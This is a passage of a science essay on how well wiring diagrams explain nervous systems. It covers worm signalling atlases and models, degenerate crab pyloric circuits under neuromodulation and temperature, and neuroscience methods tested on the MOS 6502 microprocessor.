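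The neuron RID is the clearest case. It has few outgoing wires, all weak, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes to them take two or three steps and rely on single-contact synapses, which appear in only one of four individual connectomes.

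The researchers then searched for other pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but reliably non-connected in the mutants. They found 53, probably an undercount, because pairs that used both wires and diffusing molecules would not have qualified. Some of these signals arrived within a second. Neuropeptides seemed to be acting like ordinary transmitters here, although biologists had thought of them mainly as slow influences on how excitable a neuron is.

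But extrasynaptic signalling cannot explain the whole mismatch, because the simulation still agreed poorly with measurements from mutants that lacked much of this signalling.

In the same month, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues published *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023), a draft map of where neuropeptide signals could go. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor, and kept 92 pairs of genes whose products interact at low enough concentrations to be plausible in a living worm. Then they looked up which neurons use each gene. The map links two neurons if one makes a peptide, the other makes its receptor, and they are close enough to each other.

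Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues had to judge how close two neurons must be for a peptide to signal between them, but they could check that judgement against the genes each neuron expresses. Only the ASG neurons make the peptide CAPA-1, and their fibres run through one of the four layers of the nerve ring. Neurons in all four layers have its receptor, so the peptide must be able to cross between layers. The researchers therefore rejected the idea that peptides act only between neurons in physical contact.

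Even when limited to links between neurons with fibres in the same bundle, the peptide map contained 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic map. Only 5% of the linked pairs also had a chemical synapse. The CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses, had strong peptide links in both directions with the rest of the nervous system.

These links are inferred from genes, and each means only that one neuron could affect another. Many may be unused at any given moment, or too slow or weak to show up within Randi's 30-second window. The pharynx, the worm's throat, provides some evidence for this. In the peptide map, every type of pharyngeal neuron receives at least 90% of its incoming links from outside the pharynx, but in the measured signals the pharynx is still a separate community, as it is in the wiring diagram.

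In *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2025) looked for modules, groups of neurons with closer ties to each other than to the rest. The modules in the wiring diagram matched those in the signalling atlas in the pharynx, but not elsewhere in the brain. Each network also has a "rich club" of the neurons with the most connections. The two clubs had mostly different members, although AVEL and AVER, a pair involved in backward movement, belonged to both.

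Network scientists often use modules and hubs to guess which parts of a brain work together, but here they would have predicted poorly where signals went. This result is hard to reconcile with the experiments cited in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, in which inhibiting several wiring hubs disrupted activity across the brain. Sophie Dvali suggested to The Transmitter that well-connected neurons might be active only in certain contexts or internal states. If so, an atlas made in immobilised worms would miss much of what those neurons do.

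### A better prediction from the same wiring

Leifer's group also produced the strongest evidence in favour of the wiring diagram. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, built a connectome-constrained model, meaning a simulation that allows only the connections found in the anatomy. It belongs to a family of models with the general form

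*x*(*t*+1) = *Wx*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + noise

Here *x* is the activity of every neuron, *u* is the external stimulation, and *W* contains the connection strengths, with a zero wherever the connectome has no synapse. Yan and colleagues used a similar linear equation to predict which neurons matter for movement, but Creamer and colleagues fitted the non-zero strengths to recordings from the signalling atlas.

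A model like this can produce responses in neurons that have no direct contact with the stimulated one. If neuron A drives neuron B with a strength of 0.5 and B drives neuron C with a strength of 0.4, one unit of activity in A produces 0.5 in B at the next step and 0.2 in C at the step after that. In a network with many cross-connections, a neuron's response is the sum of the effects along many such paths, and some of these effects cancel out.

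Creamer and colleagues then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the results with measurements from worms they had not used to fit it. The model predicted these worms' responses 92% as well as measurements from other real worms did. Even those measurements are imperfect predictors, because responses differ from worm to worm. If one group of worms predicted another with a score of 0.5, for example, the model would score 0.46.

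A model with many adjustable strengths might fit the data well whatever diagram it started from, so the researchers shuffled the connectome, keeping the number of connections the same, and fitted the model again. It performed much worse. According to The Transmitter, a model with no connectome also did poorly. Adding connections beyond those in the connectome did not improve the model. The real wiring evidently contains a lot of information about where signals go.

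### How both findings can hold

| | Randi and colleagues | Creamer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Connections allowed | Those in the connectome | Those in the connectome |
| Strengths and signs | Estimated from synapses and genes, then fitted under simplifying assumptions | Fitted to recordings |
| Standard of comparison | Measured responses, scored by *R*² | How well responses repeat between worms |
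| Result | *R*² below zero with estimated strengths, and still poor after fitting | 92% of the ceiling |

The 92% and the negative *R*² can't be compared directly because the two teams used different standards. They also used different models. Randi and colleagues had tried fitting the connection strengths too, so fitting alone does not explain Creamer's success. Randi and colleagues acknowledged that wrong assumptions about timing or about how neurons combine their inputs would have added to the mismatch, and the later result suggests that such assumptions caused much of it.

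A wiring diagram can therefore be a poor basis for prediction on its own but a very good one when combined with recordings. We can rule out OR for the two-input unit with a single observation, that it stays off when only A is on. The drawing still helps, because it rules out "exactly one input is on" before we observe anything.

In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) inferred connections from whole-brain recordings of 21 worms without using the anatomy, then compared these connections with the published maps. Their method estimates how a neuron's activity now depends on another's activity a set time earlier, with activity in between held fixed. Otherwise, a slow effect can look like a fast one. If neuron A affects neuron B after half a second, and A's activity changes slowly, then A's activity a quarter of a second ago will appear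 to affect B too.

The inferred connections matched the synaptic map best at short delays. Tyramine, a transmitter that triggers the worm's fast escape response, came next, followed by the slower neuromodulators. The match with serotonin peaked very late, which Kinger and colleagues attribute to the absence of food, since serotonin stimulates feeding. The method used no information about transmitters, so this ordering is encouraging. It also suggests that cruder comparisons of wiring and activity found so little agreement partly because they mixed signals of different speeds. However, the recordings had only four frames a second and covered 231 of the 302 neurons. An unrecorded neuron that drives two recorded ones could still make them appear connected.

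Creamer's result implies that diffusing molecules account for only a small part of the responses in the atlas. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer said more cautiously that wireless signalling may be very important for any individual connection, and that variation between worms could hide some of it. A signal that appears in only some worms lowers both the ceiling and the model's score.

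The model may also sometimes attribute a signal to synapses when a peptide carried it. Almost any neuron in the network can reach any other in a few steps, so there are many indirect routes, and one of them may reproduce a response that really travelled outside the wiring. The signal from RID to URX can be used to check for this error. A model that sent this signal through a chain of synapses would predict that it survives in *unc-31* mutants, as long as the mutation leaves those synapses working. In the experiment, the signal mostly did not survive.

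Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who took no part in the work, told The Transmitter that the model's good prediction was evidence of a causal relationship between the anatomical and functional connectomes, but that people outside the model still could not see where the causality came from. Creamer's model passes one intervention test, since it predicts the effect of stimulating a neuron in a worm that was not in its training data, but that does not show it would predict the effect of cutting a particular connection. Buelow proposed testing the model on a part of the worm that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system, where they could compare the model's routes with known ones.

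### What would still have to be measured

Worm researchers have far more data than they did in 1986, but they still want much more. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), the existing datasets are too small to model the whole worm and come from different animals.

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) describe what a sufficient dataset would contain. They compare the worm to a chip, and one of them, Konrad Kording, had earlier tried neuroscience methods on a microprocessor. An engineer can simulate a chip from its netlist, which lists its transistors and connections, and a rule for how each transistor's output depends on its inputs. Biologists have something like a netlist for the worm, but they lack the rules for how each neuron's output depends on its inputs and internal state. Haspel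 and colleagues call these rules input-output functions.

To find these rules, experimenters would have to stimulate or silence every input to a neuron, separately and in combination, while recording the result. Recordings alone would not be enough, because many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. Randi's atlas is a start, but Haspel and colleagues note that it gives only average, linear effects of one neuron on another. They want recordings from every neuron and muscle cell in the body, at least ten times a second and preferably a hundred. They also want to know which molecules each neuron makes, ideally from the same animals, and would need models of the worm's body and surroundings to predict behaviour from neural activity.

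They think this is feasible. With 302 neurons there are about 90,000 pairs to stimulate, and they estimate that one automated microscope could handle 50,000 worms a year. To avoid aiming a laser at single cells, they suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light, so that a flash would excite about two random neurons per worm. There are about 4.5 million possible groups of three neurons, so beyond pairs the experimenters would have to concentrate on neurons that share a target, or use a model to fill the gaps. The plan also leaves out learning, which takes too long to study in recordings that last minutes.

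Haspel and colleagues write of an earlier attempt to simulate the worm that "Data was the limiting factor all along". Creamer's result supports them on prediction, since the same wiring predicted far more once the researchers had suitable recordings to fit. The plan would initially produce a simulation that responds to any stimulus or injury as a population of real worms would. Haspel and colleagues describe testing that simulation as only the first step. Researchers would then have to experiment on it, removing individual neurons or neuromodulators, to interpret its activity in terms such as memory and decision-making.

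## A crab circuit whose known wiring produces many rhythms

Haspel and colleagues want to find out how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs. Biologists already know much of this for the stomatogastric ganglion, a much smaller group of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. By the time Nusbaum and Beenhakker (2002) reviewed the field in *A small-systems approach to motor pattern generation*, researchers had identified every synapse among these neurons and the transmitters they use.

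The neurons are large, so an experimenter can record from several at once for hours and recognise the same neuron in another animal. The ganglion also keeps producing its rhythms in a dish. Its wiring diagram comes from electrical recordings, so, unlike the worm photographs of 1986, it shows which connections inhibit their targets.

Nusbaum and Beenhakker recall that in the 1960s and early 1970s, biologists believed they could explain a behaviour once they had identified all the neurons in a circuit and their connections. The ganglion gave them a chance to test this belief.

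### How the pyloric rhythm arises

The ganglion produces two main rhythms. The gastric mill rhythm moves the teeth inside the stomach and repeats every 5 to 15 seconds. The pyloric rhythm is faster, and drives the rear part of the stomach, which filters the chewed food. Three groups of neurons, PD, LP and PY, fire bursts of pulses one after another. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, give average timings from 99 lobsters, in which the cycle repeated about every 1.5 seconds:

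| Neurons | Burst starts (seconds after PD starts) | Burst lasts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0.58 |
| LP | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| PY | 1.14 | 0.53 |

The cycle starts with a single neuron called AB, a pacemaker that can burst rhythmically without rhythmic input. Gap junctions tie it closely to the two PD neurons, so all three burst together. Their burst inhibits LP and PY, which fall silent. When the inhibition wears off, LP and PY overshoot their resting state and fire a burst of their own, an effect called post-inhibitory rebound.

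LP rebounds first because its inhibition comes mainly from AB, whose transmitter wears off quickly, while PY's comes mainly from the PD neurons, whose transmitter lasts longer. LP and PY also inhibit each other, so when PY starts firing, it helps to shut LP off. Then AB and PD burst again and silence both.

All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, so the wiring diagram shows which neurons silence which and helps explain the order in which they fire, but it gives little idea why any of them fires at all. Harris-Warrick reports in *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks* that early models with the right connections and simple threshold units, much like the two-input unit, could not reproduce the rhythm. The models became fairly good only after researchers measured how each neuron behaves by itself, including its ability to burst and rebound.

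### One diagram, several rhythms

Those good models applied to one set of chemical conditions. About 60 nerve fibres enter the crab's ganglion, carrying at least 15 signalling substances, according to Marder's *Dynamic Modulation of Neurons and Networks*. Blocking these inputs usually stops the pyloric rhythm. Harris-Warrick's laboratory at Cornell blocked them and then added one neuromodulator at a time to the dish. Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine each restarted the rhythm, but its speed, its timing and the set of active neurons differed with each chemical. Harris-Warrick concluded that "the anatomy of the network does not determine its output".

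To see how this happens, the laboratory isolated individual neurons by killing their neighbours or blocking their synapses. Dopamine made one type of neuron burst rhythmically, silenced two others and made the rest fire steadily. Neuromodulators also eliminated some synapses and strengthened others.

Neuromodulators could even reverse the sign of a connection. The PD neurons weakly inhibit a neuron called IC through a chemical synapse, but a weak electrical connection between them also tends to excite IC when PD is excited. Dopamine weakens the chemical synapse, so the electrical effect dominates and PD excites IC. Octopamine strengthens the chemical synapse, so PD inhibits IC. Worm researchers have worked hard to find the sign of each connection, but a connection like this one has no fixed sign.

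A neuron can also switch from one rhythm to another or take part in two at once. Marder describes a crab neuron, LG, that fires in time with the pyloric rhythm while the gastric mill rhythm is off, but switches to the gastric mill rhythm when experimenters start it with a peptide. Another neuron, LPG, normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, but *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* describes a peptide that makes it take part in both. Nusbaum and Beenhakker describe how a neuron called the pyloric suppressor, when active, can break up the pyloric, gastric mill and oesophageal circuits and combine some of their neurons into a single new rhythm, while the rest stop firing.

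Stimulating the neurons that naturally release these chemicals also changes the rhythms. The details differ from those seen when a ganglion is soaked in a chemical, partly because most of these neurons release more than one substance. Researchers did the stimulation experiments after Harris-Warrick took seriously the criticism that soaking a ganglion might produce effects that never occur in an animal. In living animals, the pyloric rhythm varies widely depending on how recently the animal has fed.

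### One rhythm, many circuits

Conversely, Prinz and colleagues asked how many different circuits could produce the same rhythm. They simulated a simplified pyloric circuit with three model neurons connected by seven synapses. One neuron represented AB and the PD neurons together, one represented LP, and one represented all the PY neurons.

The researchers gave each synapse a range of strengths, from zero to a level strong enough to more or less dictate the receiving neuron's voltage. They tried six strengths for each of the three synapses onto PY, and five for each of the other four. They also used five versions of the AB/PD neuron, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their ion channels, the pores that let electric current through a cell's membrane. All these versions behaved realistically in isolation. The number of possible circuits was therefore

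6³ × 5⁴ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

and Prinz and colleagues simulated every one of them, which took several months.

In 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%, the neurons burst in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on 15 measurements of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between them. A circuit passed only if each measurement was within two standard deviations of its average in the 99 real lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

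These circuits had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to maximum strength. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. Prinz and colleagues also picked out groups of circuits that differed from a chosen example by less than 10% on every measurement. Even within these groups, most synapses covered the full range of strengths.

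The 2.2% depends on which connection strengths and neurons the researchers chose to test, so it is weak evidence of how easily a real lobster could develop a working circuit. Almost 98% of the combinations failed, so the settings have to suit one another. But anyone who saw only the rhythm would still have hundreds of thousands of candidate circuits.

A real circuit must also respond properly to neuromodulators, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that this might rule out many of their candidates. Later simulations required a correct response to one neuromodulator, dopamine, and the circuits that passed still differed widely. Real crabs vary too. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* reports a two- to sixfold range across animals in measurements of ion channels and the genes for them. The same degeneracy can occur in AI models, which may solve one task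 by different procedures.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* altered the settings of 100 different models with similar pyloric rhythms. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. A wiring diagram that gave the exact strength of every synapse would therefore still omit the ion channel settings, to which this rhythm is more sensitive.

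### Heat, acid and hidden differences

If two animals produce the same rhythm with different settings, their rhythms may differ when conditions change. Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University tested this with heat. Crabs cannot regulate their body temperature, and the Atlantic water they live in ranges from below 4°C to more than 25°C.

Heat speeds up every process in a neuron, but not equally. Biologists describe the effect with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which a process speeds up for each 10°C of warming:

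rate at temperature *T* = rate at *T*₀ × Q₁₀^((*T* − *T*₀)/10)

Most ion channels have a Q₁₀ between 2 and 3. Suppose two opposing processes run at the same rate at 11°C, one with a Q₁₀ of 2 and the other with a Q₁₀ of 3. At 31°C the first runs 4 times as fast and the second 9 times as fast, so they no longer balance. If every process had the same Q₁₀, the rhythm would speed up and keep its shape.

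Between 7°C and 23°C, the crab's rhythm gets faster as the temperature rises, but each neuron keeps almost the same place in the cycle, even though the underlying processes have different Q₁₀ values. Above that range, the rhythm eventually breaks down, or "crashes". In *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) report that ganglia from different crabs respond alike at moderate temperatures but crash in different ways.

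Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, found the same with only the pacemaker neurons, AB and PD, isolated from the rest of the circuit with drugs. Above 23°C, some pacemakers sped up, some slowed down and many stopped. The team then built mathematical models of the pacemaker. Even models that behaved very similarly at 11°C diverged greatly in the heat, and a model's exact settings at 11°C determined which of two kinds of crash it had.

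An animal's history also affects how its circuit responds to heat. In the winter of 2011–12, the sea where the laboratory's crabs were caught was 6 to 8°C warmer than normal. The rhythm of these crabs looked ordinary at low temperatures but crashed only at much higher temperatures than the researchers had seen before, around 36°C in one case. They had only four such preparations, but keeping other crabs in warm tanks for several weeks also made their rhythms more resistant to heat.

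A second stress can expose a weakness that doesn't show under the first alone. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed ganglia in 2°C steps in normal, acid and alkaline fluid. The rhythms in the three fluids differed little until they were close to crashing, but they crashed at lower temperatures in acid and alkaline fluid than in normal fluid.

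These results make the test of predicting behaviour in new conditions look much harder to pass. Someone who had recorded a hundred crabs between 7°C and 23°C could accurately predict the next crab's rhythm in that range, but not how it would fail at 30°C. More recordings from the same range would hardly help, because the differences between the animals barely show there. The researcher would have to measure each crab's ion channels in detail, or heat some crabs and make predictions only about the population, not the individual.

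The same difficulty affects predictions about interventions. Blocking the current I_h had very different effects from crab to crab, which *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response* attributes to degeneracy. In simulations reported in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (Alonso and Marder, 2020), deleting a current could have different effects at different temperatures. Removing a part from one animal, in one set of conditions, may therefore be a poor guide to what that part does in general.

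### A menu of possible circuits

In *Beyond the connectome* (2012), Bargmann concluded from work like this that each map of connections contains several circuits, only some of which are active at any given time. Marder's *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) similarly argues that the connectome supplies a minimal structure from which neuromodulators construct the working circuits.

In a 2013 paper, Bargmann and Marder applied the argument to the worm, whose neuropeptides and other neuromodulators also select among its connections. When one of its sensory neurons, ADL, responds to a pheromone, the neuron's chemical synapses drive the worm away, while its gap junctions encourage the worm to gather with others. The map includes both sets of connections but doesn't show which the worm will use.

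Bargmann and Marder also revisited the touch circuit, the best success of the worm's wiring diagram. The PLM neurons, which sense touch near the tail, make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. Only one of those classes, PVC, is essential for the response, and it connects to PLM through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. A biologist who ranked the connections by number of synapses would have misjudged which ones mattered most. Bargmann and Marder wrote that early guesses about how information flowed through the worm were largely incorrect for this reason.

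They credited precise maps and identifiable neurons with letting different laboratories combine their results, and they wanted recordings, interventions and models alongside the maps. Wiring also limits what a circuit can do, as Creamer's shuffled connectomes showed for the worm.

### How biologists came to understand it

Much is nonetheless known about the crab's circuit. Harris-Warrick called the pyloric circuit the best-understood neural circuit, though he also wrote that how it works was still an important research topic. Nusbaum and Beenhakker credit the progress to about 15 laboratories studying roughly 30 neurons for some 30 years.

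The peptide proctolin speeds up a slow pyloric rhythm, but never beyond one cycle per second, although the circuit can go faster in other conditions. Scott Hooper and Marder applied it to each neuron separately. The isolated AB neuron reached two or three cycles per second, while the PD neurons did not respond. They then killed the PD neurons one at a time in an otherwise intact circuit, and found that these neurons had been slowing AB through their gap junctions. The wiring diagram showed that AB and PD were connected, but Hooper and Marder needed recordings and selective killing to discover that the PD neurons limited proctolin's effect.

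Another technique, the dynamic clamp, lets experimenters add an artificial ion channel or synapse to a living neuron. A computer reads the neuron's voltage, calculates the current that the channel would pass, and injects it. Proctolin and a second peptide, CCAP, act on the same type of current but in different, overlapping sets of neurons, and produce different rhythms. Researchers understood this difference well enough to turn the CCAP rhythm into the proctolin rhythm. They applied CCAP and used the dynamic clamp to add the current to two neurons that respond to proctolin but not to CCAP.

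Models helped researchers choose what to test. One simulation of the gastric mill rhythm predicted that the pyloric circuit sets the rhythm's speed through a particular synapse, and Marlene Bartos and colleagues confirmed this by manipulating the real circuit. *Burst-to-burst information resetting in sequential rhythmic neural activity* reports that researchers have also joined living and simulated neurons in a single circuit. This comes close to passing Jonas and Kording's test of replacing a part with a synthetic one.

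Even so, *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network* describes the origin of the pyloric rhythm as "still not rigorously understood". The paper is about the mathematics of stability. Most of the ganglion's neurons burst irregularly, almost chaotically, when isolated, yet together they keep a steady rhythm. Biologists can say which synapses and currents contribute to that rhythm, and can often predict what will happen if they change one, but they don't have a full theory of why the combination is so stable.

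## Neuroscience methods applied to a fully mapped microprocessor

Nobody designed the worm or the crab, so biologists have no blueprint to check their explanations against. They can test an explanation's predictions, but they lack ground truth, an independently known correct account of how the circuit works. Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes the resulting circular problem. Scientists need the right data to tell whether their methods of analysis work, but they need working methods to tell whether they have the right data.

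Eric Jonas, then a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Konrad Kording, then a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, applied neuroscience methods to a machine that people had designed and already understood. They analysed a chip from an old video game console as if it were an animal's brain.

### A chip with three behaviours

The MOS 6502 is a microprocessor from 1975 that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran Atari's first popular games console. Like other microprocessors, it consists mainly of transistors, which are switches with three terminals. The voltage at one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two.

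A group called Visual6502 worked out the wiring from the chip itself. They dissolved the packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through light microscopes, and assembled 72 pictures into one large image. Software and people then traced the wires, much as biologists trace neurons, to produce a netlist of 3,510 transistors. The group had to infer another 1,018, which keep a wire at a high voltage unless something pulls it low, because the photographs didn't show the layer that would have revealed them. Even with these inferences, the wiring diagram is accurate enough for a simulated chip to run commercial games.

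Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and called the three games the chip's behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and did not yet include the joystick hardware, so each "behaviour" was the chip starting up a game and drawing its opening frames. But the researchers could read the state of every transistor at every moment and change any of them, which no one can do with a brain.

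Jonas and Kording also knew what the methods ought to find. A microprocessor repeats a short cycle: it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. The instruction might be to add two numbers held in registers, which store eight binary digits each. The decoder then switches on the part of the chip that does arithmetic, which contains an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, such as the AND and OR units described earlier, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Computer science students learn this account in their first years, and it hardly mentions individual transistors. For each method, Jonas and Kording asked whether it brought anyone closer to this account.

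### Sorting transistors by their connections

They began with the wiring. In 2015 they had published an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections and the distances between them, and had tried it on the part of the chip that holds three of its registers. It found several types of transistor. One type stores values in step with the chip's clock, the regular signal that keeps its parts synchronised. Two others mostly work as inverters, which turn "on" into "off" and vice versa. Another controls when the registers put data on a shared set of wires.

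These groups are real and would help someone trying to work out the circuit. But all the transistors on the netlist are physically the same, so a "type" here means a position in the circuit. The algorithm also didn't label the groups. The researchers could say what each one did because they already knew how registers work, and they could not have learned from the result that the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

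The same netlist had made it possible to simulate the chip perfectly, and Jonas and Kording call it the crucial first step for everything else they did. The simulation passes the prediction and intervention tests, but it needed both the netlist and the rule for how a transistor responds to its inputs, and biologists still lack such rules for neurons. In a question-and-answer session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Kording said no one knew how much neural activity could be predicted from a complete connectome. Creamer's worm model has since produced encouraging results on this question for one animal, but it needed recordings as well as the map.

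### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording next lesioned the chip by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on, rather than removing it, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

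(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The chip has no transistors specialised for Donkey Kong, since its designers finished it years before anyone wrote the game. Yet disabling any one of 186 transistors stopped only one of the three games. A neuroscientist who found a cell that an animal needed for one behaviour but not for two others might well conclude that the cell was specialised for that behaviour. Applied to the chip, the same reasoning would wrongly identify some transistors as specialised for Donkey Kong.

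An imaginary adder shows how such a result can arise. To add the rightmost digits of two binary numbers, the circuit outputs one digit and, if both inputs are 1, carries 1 into the next column. Two transistors, A and B, control the carry. The first number's digit switches A, the second number's digit switches B, and the circuit carries only when both are on. If A is stuck on, the carry depends on B alone. Adding 0 and 1 then gives the digit 1 and a carry of 1, which is binary 11, or 3, instead of 1.

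| First digit | Second digit | Correct total | Total with A stuck on | Total with B stuck on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The damaged adder gets three sums out of four right. If Donkey Kong adds 0 and 1 in that order while starting up, and the other two games don't, then forcing A on will stop only Donkey Kong. But the transistor helps with the carry in every program that adds. Someone who thought of A as the Donkey Kong transistor would wrongly expect a fourth game that adds 0 and 1 in that order to keep working, and Donkey Kong to fail even if a programmer swapped the two numbers. Someone who knew that A helps with the carry could predict both results correctly.

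Neuropsychologists put more trust in a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first behaviour but not the second, and another lesion does the opposite. They often take this as evidence that the two behaviours depend on separate mechanisms. The imaginary adder can also produce a double dissociation. If Space Invaders adds 1 and 0 but never 0 and 1, forcing B on will stop Space Invaders but not Donkey Kong, even though A and B are side by side in the same gate. Specialists in brain lesions know that such inferences are risky. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* cites earlier work on how unreliable both single and double dissociations can be.

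The kind of damage matters as well. If A were stuck off instead of on, the circuit would never carry and only 1 + 1 would give the wrong answer, so a different set of games might fail. The 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter may perform operations that these games don't use before their first frame.

Lesions are more informative when a part has one job. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and finds that those with a faulty display tend to have a damaged video card. This conclusion is correct and would help a repairer, but it doesn't explain how a video card works. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling the console's whole graphics chip might separate functions in the same rough way. They also think single-transistor lesions would have been much more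 meaningful if the microprocessor had been repeating one operation, such as an addition, instead of running a game.

### Recordings that looked like a brain's

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning what makes it fire most. To do the same for transistors, the researchers counted every switch from off to on as a spike. They then compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn in Space Invaders. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows tuning curves for five of them, some with a single neat peak. None of the five has a direct role in setting brightness.

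Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. For example, a program might clear its memory while the screen is black and then draw a bright title. Transistors that help clear memory would be most active when pixels are dark, so they would look like darkness detectors. Their activity would be good for predicting brightness, but changing the screen would not change what they do.

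The researchers then looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, which suggested that each transistor went its own way. But a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would switch at the same moment. This isn't a paradox, because weak correlations add up. If *N* units are each active with probability *p*, and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the number active together is

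*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With 64 units and a correlation of only 0.05, the term in square brackets is 4.15, so the variance is about four times what it would be if the units were independent. Recordings from neurons also show weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups, and neuroscientists have hoped to use this pattern to learn how neurons interact. The chip produced remarkably similar statistics even though its interactions are very simple, so the pattern is little help in identifying the kind of system that produced it.

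Electrodes and brain scanners often pick up the combined activity of many neurons. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors. As in brain signals, different regions had different rhythms, and power fell with frequency roughly as a power law. The researchers had expected a few sharp frequencies instead. Some neuroscientists take a power law in brain signals as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder. The chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation and carry no messages between regions, although some neuroscientists have suggested that rhythms do this in the brain.

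### Tracing influence between regions

Granger causality is a popular way to look for influence in recordings. It compares two predictions of a signal *Y*, one from *Y*'s own past and one that also uses the past of another signal, *X*:

*Y*(*t*) = *a*₁*Y*(*t*−1) + … + *a*₂₀*Y*(*t*−20) + error

*Y*(*t*) = *a*₁*Y*(*t*−1) + … + *a*₂₀*Y*(*t*−20) + *b*₁*X*(*t*−1) + … + *b*₂₀*X*(*t*−20) + error

*X* "Granger-causes" *Y* if the past values of both signals predict *Y* reliably better than *Y*'s past values alone. Jonas and Kording applied this test to the averaged signals from five regions of the chip. Their version used 20 past steps and also took the other recorded regions into account.

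The method correctly found that the decoder affects the registers and the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. It also correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register where the chip does most of its arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

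The equations may explain both kinds of error. If *Y* is so regular that its own past predicts it perfectly, adding the past of a real cause cannot reduce the prediction error. If something unrecorded drives both signals and reaches *X* slightly earlier, *X* will help predict *Y* without affecting it. Statisticians know this, and Kording said in *PLOS Science Wednesday* that they define such connections only as statistical regularities. But every experimentalist Kording had discussed this with wanted to interpret the connections as causes.

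### Six patterns for 3,510 transistors

The last method used all the transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation starts with a table *X* of activity, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and looks for two much smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

*X* ≈ *WH*

The researchers used six patterns because that gave the most interpretable result. *H* lists how strong each pattern is at each moment, and *W* lists how much each transistor takes part in each pattern. No entry in *W* or *H* may be negative, so patterns can add up but not cancel. For the 100,000 moments analysed, *X* contains 351 million numbers, while *W* and *H* together contain about 621,000.

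Jonas and Kording compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. Of everything the seven methods found, these facts come closest to a textbook description of the processor. But Jonas and Kording needed the list of known signals to recognise them. Without it, they would have had six patterns that summarised the data compactly but explained little about how the processor works.

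### Failed methods and complete data

People cite the experiment in support of two claims. The first is that these methods, used in the standard way, did not recover how the chip computes. The experiment shows this very clearly, because how the chip works was already known and the data had no noise.

The other claim is that complete data cannot yield understanding, and Jonas and Kording come close to it when they write that unlimited data is "in no way sufficient" for understanding the brain. The chip experiment supports them if they mean that data still have to be interpreted. But the failure of seven methods is not evidence that another would fail. The data were also limited. They covered every transistor at every moment, but only during the start-up of three games, and the chip can do many things in other programs that those recordings don't contain. Jonas and Kording's own conclusion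 about the chip is narrower, that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

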